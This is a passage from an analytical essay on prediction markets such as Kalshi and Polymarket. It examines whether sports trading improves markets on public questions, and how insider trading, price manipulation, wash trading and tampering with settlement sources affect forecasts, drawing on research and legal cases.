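Total trading on the two exchanges grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, from $4.7 billion in November 2024 to $26 billion in May 2026 (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). If sports had helped the useful questions, we would expect trading on them to have grown as well. Schwarz concludes that the boom is "not consistently spilling over."

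I would soften that conclusion in two ways.

The money now covers about twice as many questions, and a thinly traded price may still be better than none. The 2024 peak was also unusual. Schwarz attributes that November's spike to two questions, Trump's inauguration ($400 million) and Romania's annulled election ($327 million). Without them, the $534 million peak would fall below the later figure, unless that peak is an average over more than ten months.

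Without sports, trading might also have collapsed after the election. Total volume on the two exchanges fell to $1.7 billion by February 2025, so sports money may have helped even if the markets on public questions only held steady.

### Did the prices become more accurate?

Schwarz recorded each question's price 7, 30 and 90 days before the question settled, and compared it with the outcome. Accuracy on the useful questions improved until early 2025. It has fallen slightly since, but by no more than chance could explain.

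He also found that, among questions that lasted at least 90 days, the heavily traded ones had more accurate prices on both exchanges. These longer questions were about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter questions. If more trading does improve long-running markets, that would weaken the subsidy argument, because gamblers prefer quick results.

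These results depend heavily on what Schwarz counts as useful, which excludes election results, weather and company earnings. Earnings are one of Zitzewitz's main examples of a market that benefits from sports, so the series can't show whether Zitzewitz is right. Schwarz concedes that earnings forecasts could be useful in theory, but he finds the actual contracts formulaic.

The questions may also have become harder. If the exchanges listed questions with less certain outcomes in 2025, the Brier scores (lower is better) would get worse even if the traders were as good as before. Schwarz tried to limit this problem by comparing similar questions on the same exchange, but even similar questions can be harder in some years than others because the news changes.

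The link between volume and accuracy also doesn't show that trading improves prices. Traders may prefer questions on which information is plentiful, such as interest rates, and those prices would be fairly accurate anyway. Schwarz also seems to use each question's total volume, much of which comes after the price he is testing and so can't have improved it.

Surprises can push the numbers the other way. Suppose two contracts are each priced at 10 cents one month before they settle. The first event never looks likely, hardly anyone trades it, and it doesn't happen. News makes the second look likely, people rush to trade it, and it happens. Based on those earlier prices, the busy contract scores 0.81 and the quiet one 0.01, where lower is better, even if 10% was the right estimate for both. This could hide a benefit from trading, particularly for short questions about wars and politics.

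### Elections, economics and crypto in 2026

Schwarz's data end before most of the growth in 2026. Kalshi's trading outside sports has risen since then, and Sieroty's figures imply that it rose from about $6.6 billion in October to $8.4 billion in November. But the midterms were on November 3, so election trading probably explains little of that increase.

Radde's figures for elections combine Kalshi and Polymarket, starting in July 2024, and count each contract as $1:

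| Election year | President | Congress | Governors | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.96 billion | $0.38 billion | under $0.01 billion | $0.11 billion | $8.46 billion |
| 2025 | – | $0.01 billion | $0.08 billion | $0.80 billion | $0.89 billion |
| 2026 | – | $1.87 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.18 billion | $2.69 billion |
| 2028, so far | $3.14 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | $3.14 billion |

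Trading on Congress grew almost fivefold between 2024 and 2026, which is the most encouraging figure here for the subsidy argument. But Kalshi could offer those contracts for only a month in 2024, and 2026 had no presidential race to compete for traders' attention. The $3.14 billion already traded on the 2028 election probably overstates the money involved, since many possible candidates are long shots whose contracts cost a few cents.

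The 2024 presidential race, held before Kalshi had any sports contracts, drew about three times as much trading as the 2026 midterms, so elections can evidently attract traders without sports betting. On Polymarket, election contracts made up 77% of trading in the last month of the 2024 campaign but only 3.4% in 2026, according to TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026).

The new election money was also concentrated in a few races and accounts. By August, Senate races in Texas, Maine and Michigan and one House race in Kentucky had each drawn several times as much as the next-highest race, and ten accounts had generated 17% of Polymarket's congressional volume, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. That doesn't look like many sports fans trying out politics, although trading on these exchanges is usually concentrated.

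The effect on economic markets is harder to judge. Financial and economic contracts are under 1% of Kalshi's volume, but the exchange has grown so much that 1% of a month's trading is now more than its total for December 2024. Trading in economic contracts could therefore have grown a lot while their share shrank, but without a monthly series for them, there is no way to tell. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) still found that many markets had too little liquidity for serious hedging.

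Trading on crypto has clearly grown, but mostly in markets with little value as forecasts. Garcia (2026) reports that people traded more than $60 million in one day on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. At that rate, eight days of trading would exceed a month of trading on all the questions Schwarz counts as useful.

### Which questions get listed?

More money can't improve the price on a question that no exchange has listed. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, examined 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Kalshi and Polymarket. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the exchanges listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a soccer tournament, which drew $54.4 million in trading. They listed four contracts directly about Sudan's civil war, which drew $41,000.

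Adegbenro's explanation is that some questions are much easier to settle than others. A soccer match has a scheduled end and an official score, and the exchange can reuse the same wording for other matches. In a civil war, people may disagree about who controls a city or whether a ceasefire has begun. On a scale from 0 to 4 for ease of settlement, sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, foreign policy 1.36 and conflict 0.67.

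To test this, Adegbenro compiled a separate list of 131 elections, coups, wars and similar events, and checked which of them had at least one contract. The third of events that were easiest to settle were 10 percentage points more likely to have a contract than the hardest third. Adegbenro had set 20 points in advance as the standard for success, and so reports the test as failed. The sample was so small that the test could detect only large effects, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

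Among listed contracts, the easier ones attracted less trading. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about half as much trading. This makes sense if exchanges accept a difficult question only when it is sure to attract attention. Rules for a possible US attack on Venezuela were hard to write, but the question drew enough traders to justify the effort.

Ease of settlement can't be the only explanation, though. Nigeria's 2023 presidential election should have been simple to settle, yet it had three contracts and about $4,600 of trading. Non-sports trading on Africa rose from $0.26 million in 2023 to $7.94 million in 2025. But about half of all non-sports trading on Africa was on possible US military action, mostly in Somalia, so the trading may reflect American interests more than African ones.

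Sports income might help by paying people to write and settle difficult contracts. The exchanges seem to have enough money for easy ones. Kalshi listed 888 contracts on which song would top the charts in Brazil or Costa Rica, and they attracted $618 of trading in total.

### How could anyone show cause and effect?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of sports betting on other contracts. Schwarz's series covers a period when sports betting grew, but it can't show what would have happened without that growth. A better test would use a change in sports trading that had nothing to do with politics or economics.

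Researchers could test whether sports money has improved the markets on public questions by studying a state that blocks only sports contracts. Nevada could become such a state if the Ninth Circuit's ruling takes effect, because the court left election contracts for a lower court to consider. Researchers could then compare Nevada with Arizona, where a court has temporarily stopped the state from regulating the exchanges. The necessary data exist, since Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymized records that included traders' home areas.

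Suppose that before the block, 40 of every 100,000 adults in Nevada and 50 in Arizona make their first trade outside sports each month. Afterward, the numbers are 28 and 48. Nevada's fell by 12 and Arizona's by 2, so the block apparently reduced the number of new traders in Nevada by 10 per 100,000 adults a month. That would support the subsidy argument. If Nevada's number rose to 46 instead, that would suggest that sports had been drawing people away from other contracts.

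This test would show little about prices, because traders across the country share the same order book and Nevada has only about 1% of the US population. It also wouldn't work in a state where Kalshi withdrew completely. *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that the company was pausing in Utah, for example.

The start of a sports season is a better way to study prices because it affects the whole country. Researchers could measure the gap between buying and selling prices on Kalshi's political contracts before and after the football season begins, and compare it with the gap on matching contracts at PredictIt, which has no sports. If Kalshi's gap shrank from 3 cents to 2.4 while PredictIt's shrank from 5 to 4.8, the estimated effect of the season would be a reduction of 0.4 cents. An odd-numbered year would be best, since in even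 years the football season overlaps with national election campaigns. The 2026 World Cup is a poor test because Kalshi introduced Bitcoin perpetual futures in the same month.

A study of traders or price gaps could produce an answer within a year, but a study of accuracy would probably have to combine many seasons. Suppose the difference between two matched contracts' Brier scores typically varies by about 0.1 from one event to the next. Reliably detecting an improvement of 0.01 would then take roughly 1,600 separate events before the season and another 1,600 after it.

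## Do insiders and manipulators make prices better or worse?

The more money a market attracts, the more people can gain by cheating in it, and different kinds of cheating affect the price differently. Before a football game, a team doctor who knows that the quarterback is injured might bet against the team, which moves the price toward the truth. A rich fan might buy so many of the team's contracts that the team looks like the favorite, which moves the price away from the truth until someone corrects it. Or the quarterback might bet on the other team and lose on purpose. This changes the result itself, so an honest forecast of the game becomes wrong.

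### Trading on a secret

Robin Hanson thinks markets need people like the doctor. In Forbes' *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026), he says people who know more should make more money, because "that's how they get paid for the information they contribute." Alexander agrees, writing in Astral Codex Ten that insider trading hurts other traders but helps anyone who wants an accurate price.

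The 2025 Nobel Peace Prize fits this argument. Twelve hours before the announcement, a large bet on the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado raised her price on Polymarket from 4 cents to 73, and she won. An account that claims to have interviewed the bettor suggests that they found a draft of the announcement on the prize's website, so they may not have been an insider. Either way, the price became much more accurate, but few people had a decision that depended on knowing the winner twelve hours early.

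Insiders can also make a price less accurate over the life of a contract by discouraging other people's research. Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of approval, and analysts who study it would keep the price at 70 cents for the 100 days before the decision. The expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If the analysts expect the company's staff to trade on the last day and take most of the profit, they may not do the research. The price then stays at 50 cents for 99 days, which scores 0.25, and on the last day the staff's trades move it close to the correct outcome. The average score is about 0.248, worse than the 0.21 expected without insiders, even though the final price is nearly perfect.

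Enough insider trading could in theory close a market. Bartlett and O'Hara cite 1991 work by Hyun Song Shin in which a bookmaker who faces too many insiders stops taking bets. This hasn't happened on Kalshi, because other customers' losses cover what market makers lose to insiders, as they did on the Bezos contract. Joshua Mitts, a professor at Columbia Law School, warns in *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that ordinary customers will avoid an exchange with a reputation for insiders. There is little sign of that so far at Kalshi, which has grown since the Bezos contract.

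### The bets on Maduro and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who they say helped plan and carry out the raid, with betting on it. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), the indictment alleges that Van Dyke spent $33,934 in 13 trades between December 27 and January 2 and made a $409,881 profit. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on December 7.

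If Van Dyke held the contracts until they paid out, these figures imply he paid an average of about 8 cents each. At that price, Maduro's removal still looked very unlikely, even while someone who allegedly knew about the raid was buying. The informed trader in Kyle's model behaves similarly, buying gradually to avoid revealing the secret. An insider wants the price to stay wrong until they have finished buying, which limits how much anyone else can learn from it.

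The bets on the US strike on Iran were more visible. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million on the strike of February 28. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. A shipping company that saw that price would have had little reason to act on it, and about an hour before the news became public.

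A warning at that point was most useful to the people under attack. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain as they happen, and International Business Times' *Insider Trading?* reports investigators' fears that unusual bets could reveal military action before governments announce it. This is the hardest objection for Hanson to answer, because if secret bets make the market price for a strike accurate early enough to be useful, the enemy gets the warning too, and if they don't, the public gains almost nothing.

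The objection is weaker for other secrets. A bet that reveals that a company's product is failing may hurt the company but help its customers. Traders also appear to have known in advance about Google's search rankings and Taylor Swift's engagement. Leaks like these endanger nobody, though few people seem to have needed the forecasts.

### What the law forbids

Mitts and Ofir explain that American commodity law allows trading on lawfully obtained commercial information if it involves no deception or fraud. A farmer who knows that the local harvest has failed can trade wheat futures, which makes the price more accurate. Traders break the law when they misuse information that belongs to someone else.

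Congress specifically banned trading on government secrets in a provision known as the Eddie Murphy rule, after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about a stolen crop report. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) identifies the Van Dyke case as the first with insider trading charges under this rule. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* also lists charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information.

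The defense argued that Van Dyke's contracts weren't swaps, so the commodities law didn't apply. The judge refused to dismiss the case, but the question remains open for trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). The dispute over basketball contracts matters here too, because a narrow definition of a swap could make insider trading harder to punish.

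The law does not clearly cover trading on other secrets. Mitts and Ofir point out that wire fraud generally requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, which is doubtful for a singer's wedding plans. They want the CFTC to clarify that its main anti-fraud rule covers anyone who breaks a duty of confidentiality, including soldiers and company staff. Prosecutors have already charged a Google engineer with using company information to trade on Polymarket.

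### How much insider trading is there?

Nobody can count insiders directly, so researchers look for trades that an insider would make. Mitts and Ofir examined more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's trading in each contract on five signs:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's
- how large it was compared with the same person's usual bets
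- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how one-sided it was

Traders in the 210,718 flagged cases won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in abnormal profit. That averages about $680 a case, so most of the cases must be much smaller than the famous ones.

A win rate of 70% isn't suspicious by itself, since anyone who buys contracts at 70 cents should win about that often. Profit is also one of the five signs Mitts and Ofir used to flag traders, so the group's win rate is high partly because they selected winners. They found the rate far too high to be luck, but a trader can beat chance without secret information. In the Columbia interview, Mitts says that people who built detailed models of the 2024 election would also count as informed traders.

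Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" because they left out sales, positions under $500 and insiders who kept their bets small. The figure is a reasonable lower bound on informed trading, but not on insider trading, because nobody knows how much of the money came from skill.

For the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), researchers used a simpler test. They looked for accounts that spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are right, such bets should win at most 35% of the time. Out of 66,425 of them, 14% won, but the rate depended heavily on the subject:

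| Subject | Large longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All contracts | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What politicians will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defense | 51.8% |

The bets behind the military figure are not independent. When the US struck Iran in June 2025, contracts on a strike by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday all resolved to Yes. One surprise can therefore produce many winning bets, and a few surprises could account for much of the 52%. Traders may also have underestimated the risk of war for reasons unrelated to inside information.

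The researchers tried to separate insiders from lucky traders by checking how many accounts won at least 90% of their longshot bets. On contracts whose outcomes hardly anyone can know in advance, such as elections, 11% of accounts did, compared with 18% on contracts that depend on a government, an army or a central bank. The gap is some evidence of inside knowledge, but the count includes accounts that made only one bet and won it, which may have been luck.

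The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. In the last twelve hours before military contracts closed, winning longshot bets mostly outnumbered losing ones. But counting back from the close distorts the sample, as it does with the late prices of hockey games. A contract closes early if the event happens, so a bet placed the night before a strike falls within the last twelve hours and counts as a winner, while the same bet in a quiet week may come days before the deadline and be left out. The researchers also counted back from when Polymarket settled the contract, so some winners may have been reacting quickly to the first public reports.

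Insiders are even harder to identify because traders now run programs that look for suspicious bets and copy them, so one leak can produce dozens of suspicious accounts. The copied bets may also do more to correct the price than the insider's own bets.

### Trading to move the price

Someone might also bet against their own beliefs to change the forecast that others see. A campaign could buy its candidate's contracts to encourage donors. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such bets can make prices more accurate. As *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarizes their argument, the manipulator's money makes it more profitable for others to become informed.

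In Kyle's model, a manipulator's orders have the same effect as extra noise trading, which makes informed trading more profitable and so attracts more informed traders. This happens only if other traders don't know which way the manipulator will push the price but know roughly how much manipulation to expect, and if they have time to do the research. A manipulator who surprises a thin market an hour before the news will face less opposing trading.

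Experiments support the claim that manipulation need not make prices worse. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in 2006 in which some traders earned extra for moving the price. The other traders expected this and discounted the biased orders, so prices were as accurate as they were without manipulators. But these traders knew that manipulators were present, and traders in real markets may not.

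To test whether manipulation works outside the laboratory, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed their own trades in the Iowa market during the 2000 election and studied suspected manipulation in older betting markets. Prices moved at first but soon returned to about where they had been. This is good evidence that modest attempts to move prices have only a brief effect. It is weaker evidence about manipulators who keep buying, and successful manipulation may have gone unrecorded.

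David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined every trade on Intrade, an Irish exchange, in the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential election. They found that one trader kept buying Mitt Romney contracts, supplied about a third of the money bet on him, and lost almost $4 million. Obama's price stayed several points lower on Intrade than on Betfair because other traders didn't close the gap. The trader may have wanted Romney to look competitive, which would have been cheap compared with campaign advertising. But they could also have believed in Romney's chances or been hedging, and the trading records don't show which.

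A large bet can also look like manipulation when it isn't. In 2024, a French trader put tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and some observers suspected the trader of trying to inflate Trump's odds. But the trader had commissioned polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote, and made about $85 million on the bets.

### Fake volume

Some traders inflate a market's volume without trying to change its price. In a wash trade, one person controls both the buyer and the seller. If that person sells 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times at 50 cents, the exchange records 10,000 contracts of trading, but nobody has taken any risk or revealed an opinion.

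In 2025, Sethi and three colleagues at Columbia looked for fake trading on Polymarket by searching for accounts that opened and closed positions quickly and traded mostly with other accounts that did the same. They estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years was fake. The share reached nearly 60% in one week of December 2024 and fell below 5% by May 2025. Chaos Labs, a crypto risk firm, estimated in 2024 that about a third of trading on Polymarket's presidential contract was fake.

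Such estimates depend on how well a method distinguishes wash traders from ordinary trading programs, which also buy and sell quickly. Wash traders were probably hoping for a reward, since cryptocurrency companies often give free tokens to their most active users. Wash trading also cost little, because Polymarket charged almost no fees for most of this period.

Fake volume does less direct harm to a forecast than a manipulated price, but it can make a thin market look reliable. Journalists quote heavily traded contracts far more often, so a wash trader could draw more attention to a poorly informed price without moving it. Fake volume also makes any comparison based on Polymarket's older volume figures less certain.

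### Changing the official record

A contract pays out according to the source named in its rules, so someone who controls that source can win without changing what happened. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The payout depended on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. A few hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened, and Polymarket paid the Yes side. The advance then disappeared from the map. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Its author, Scott Alexander, guesses that the cheater made several hundred thousand dollars.

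This kind of cheating makes a good forecast look wrong. A price near zero was a good forecast for Myrnohrad until someone altered the map. The false map could also have led people who used it for other purposes, and had never heard of Polymarket, to believe that the town had fallen.

Traders can also manipulate the process that decides the result. On Kalshi, a member of staff applies the rules. Polymarket refers disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote with their coins. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their coins to the winners. This rewards voting with the majority, although it is meant to reward honesty, so people who only want to keep their coins may join a group that seems likely to win. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US pushed for a Yes when few people were voting. With two minutes left in the vote,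 Polymarket's staff said the answer was No, but they switched to Yes when they saw that it was too late to change the result.

### Five minutes of Bitcoin

Dai and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of people changing a result. In February 2026, Polymarket began offering contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose a trader holds 50,000 Yes contracts, and with ten seconds left Bitcoin is $5 below its starting price. The trader can buy enough Bitcoin to raise the price by $10, collect $50,000, and sell the Bitcoin again. This is profitable if the trader loses less on the Bitcoin trades than the contracts gain.

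After the contracts launched, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was close to 50 cents, when a small push matters most. In those windows, about a quarter of the price change disappeared within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would have lasted.

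Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When late trading in these windows went against a side that had at least a 90% chance just before the end, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The researchers identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in these windows, while small traders lost $7.6 million.

Some of this follows from the choice of windows and accounts. Heavy selling at the last moment would make more favorites lose even if the sellers had innocent reasons, and the 821 accounts were selected because they made money. More convincing evidence came in August, when Polymarket stopped using a single price and began averaging the last 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push counts for only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared. Accounts that the same method had flagged for making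 $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

Longer windows also help. On Polymarket's 15-minute contract, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The five-minute contracts are also among the least useful as forecasts, so the exchange would lose little information by dropping them.

### Contracts that one person can decide

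Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, showed how easily one person can decide a contract. At the end of an earnings call, he said he had been following the bets on which words the company would use, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3," all of which were on the list. Armstrong was worth about $10 billion and the market about $50,000, so he probably did it for fun, and he later called it trolling.

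Changing an election result means changing thousands of votes, which is expensive and involves many people who might talk, whereas one person can read out five words at no cost. Contracts whose outcome one person decides are therefore the easiest to rig. Those decided by a government or an army are more exposed to leaks, because more people know the plan.

George Santos, a former congressman, traded on private information about a question whose outcome he controlled, and he also moved the price. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), he bet in February on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, and made misleading public statements to move the prices of contracts he planned to buy. Kalshi banned him for life and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit of $17,839.57. The CFTC also fined him and banned him from trading for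 three years (Dawson, 2026, *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*).

A penalty of four times the profit deters people who care only about money if they expect Kalshi to catch them more than a quarter of the time. Santos was easy to catch because his name was in the question, but a friend betting for him would have been harder to find.

### What sport has learned about fixing

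Sports leagues have dealt with this problem for more than a century, and bets on individual players have made it worse. In 2024, the National Basketball Association banned Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors for life. He had left a game early, saying he was ill, so that bets on him to play badly would win. One bettor had staked $80,000 on a parlay that would have paid $1.1 million. The sportsbook noticed the unusual bet and didn't pay it.

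A pitcher can fix a bet on a single pitch without help from teammates and without losing the game. In November 2025, prosecutors accused two Cleveland Guardians pitchers of arranging particular pitches with bettors. A single bad pitch rarely affects who wins, so the player gives up little by throwing one, and it is hard for anyone else to notice.

Major League Baseball responded by getting the main sportsbooks to limit bets on single pitches to $200 and keep them out of parlays. At even odds, a group trying to win $20,000 on one pitch would need about 100 accounts. The parlay ban matters as much, because a parlay can turn a small stake into a large payout.

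In its June proposal for the new rule, the CFTC said that a link to injuries, referees' decisions or single plays would count against a contract but not automatically ban it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) attributes this to concern about manipulation. The final rule probably still allows contracts on a player's points in a game, which is close to what Porter fixed. These contracts are popular in Kalshi's parlays.

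On Polymarket, the share of large longshot bets on sports that won rose from 5.2% to 9.4% between late 2025 and early 2026. The Data Collective suggests that the growth of contracts on individual players made these markets easier to exploit. But 9.4% is still low for bets priced at up to 35 cents, so it isn't much evidence of fixing.

### Catching cheats and removing the incentive

An exchange can look for cheats only if it knows who its customers are. Kalshi requires government identification, and its rules bar people from trading on important nonpublic information or on events they can influence. Polymarket published similar rules in March 2026, but its international exchange doesn't verify identities, and one person can open many accounts. Mitts says the authorities could trace Van Dyke easily because he used a personal email address.

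Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that CFTC-regulated exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a reporting system that starts on January 29, 2027. Combined with a league's list of players and staff, these data could show whether someone is betting on their own game, but they would be less useful for identifying an insider's cousin or former roommate who bets on a tip.

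Changing the contract can work better than looking for cheats, as the switch to an average Bitcoin price did. An exchange could require two independent sources for a map, limit how much anyone can bet on one person's behavior, or avoid very precise dates. In the Data Collective's sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, Yes cost an average of 10 cents for a single day and 43 cents for periods longer than a week. Someone who knew that an attack was coming could make a profit of $9,000 on a $1,000 bet at the lower price, but only about $1,300 at the higher one. But honest readers would also learn more from the precise contract about when to expect an attack.

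### Scandals need a base rate

Alexander compares stories about cheating to stories about self-driving cars running over cats. He argues that one lurid example shows little unless we also know how often such things happen, what harm they do and what the alternatives are. In January 2026, he wrote that Polymarket resolved about 1,000 contracts a month and Kalshi about 5,000. At that rate, a new scandal every week would affect fewer than one contract in 1,000.

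Some of the alleged scandals aren't real either. That month, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing just before the 65-minute mark, which made a contract priced at 2 cents pay out. A viral post suggested she had bet on it. But she could have won only about $4,000, and with thousands of contracts a month, some 2-cent bets are bound to win.

The best available rate by money is also low. Mitts and Ofir's $143 million is about a quarter of 1% of the $54.4 billion that the Data Collective counts on Polymarket between 2021 and early 2026, though the periods differ and both totals have problems. Neither rate includes undetected cheating.

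An average over all contracts can still hide a serious problem in a few of them. Most contracts are on games, prices and other routine subjects, but the signs of inside knowledge are strongest in military contracts, for which Schwarz also found the clearest demand. Someone using a price to judge the risk of a war therefore has more reason to worry about insiders than the overall rate suggests.
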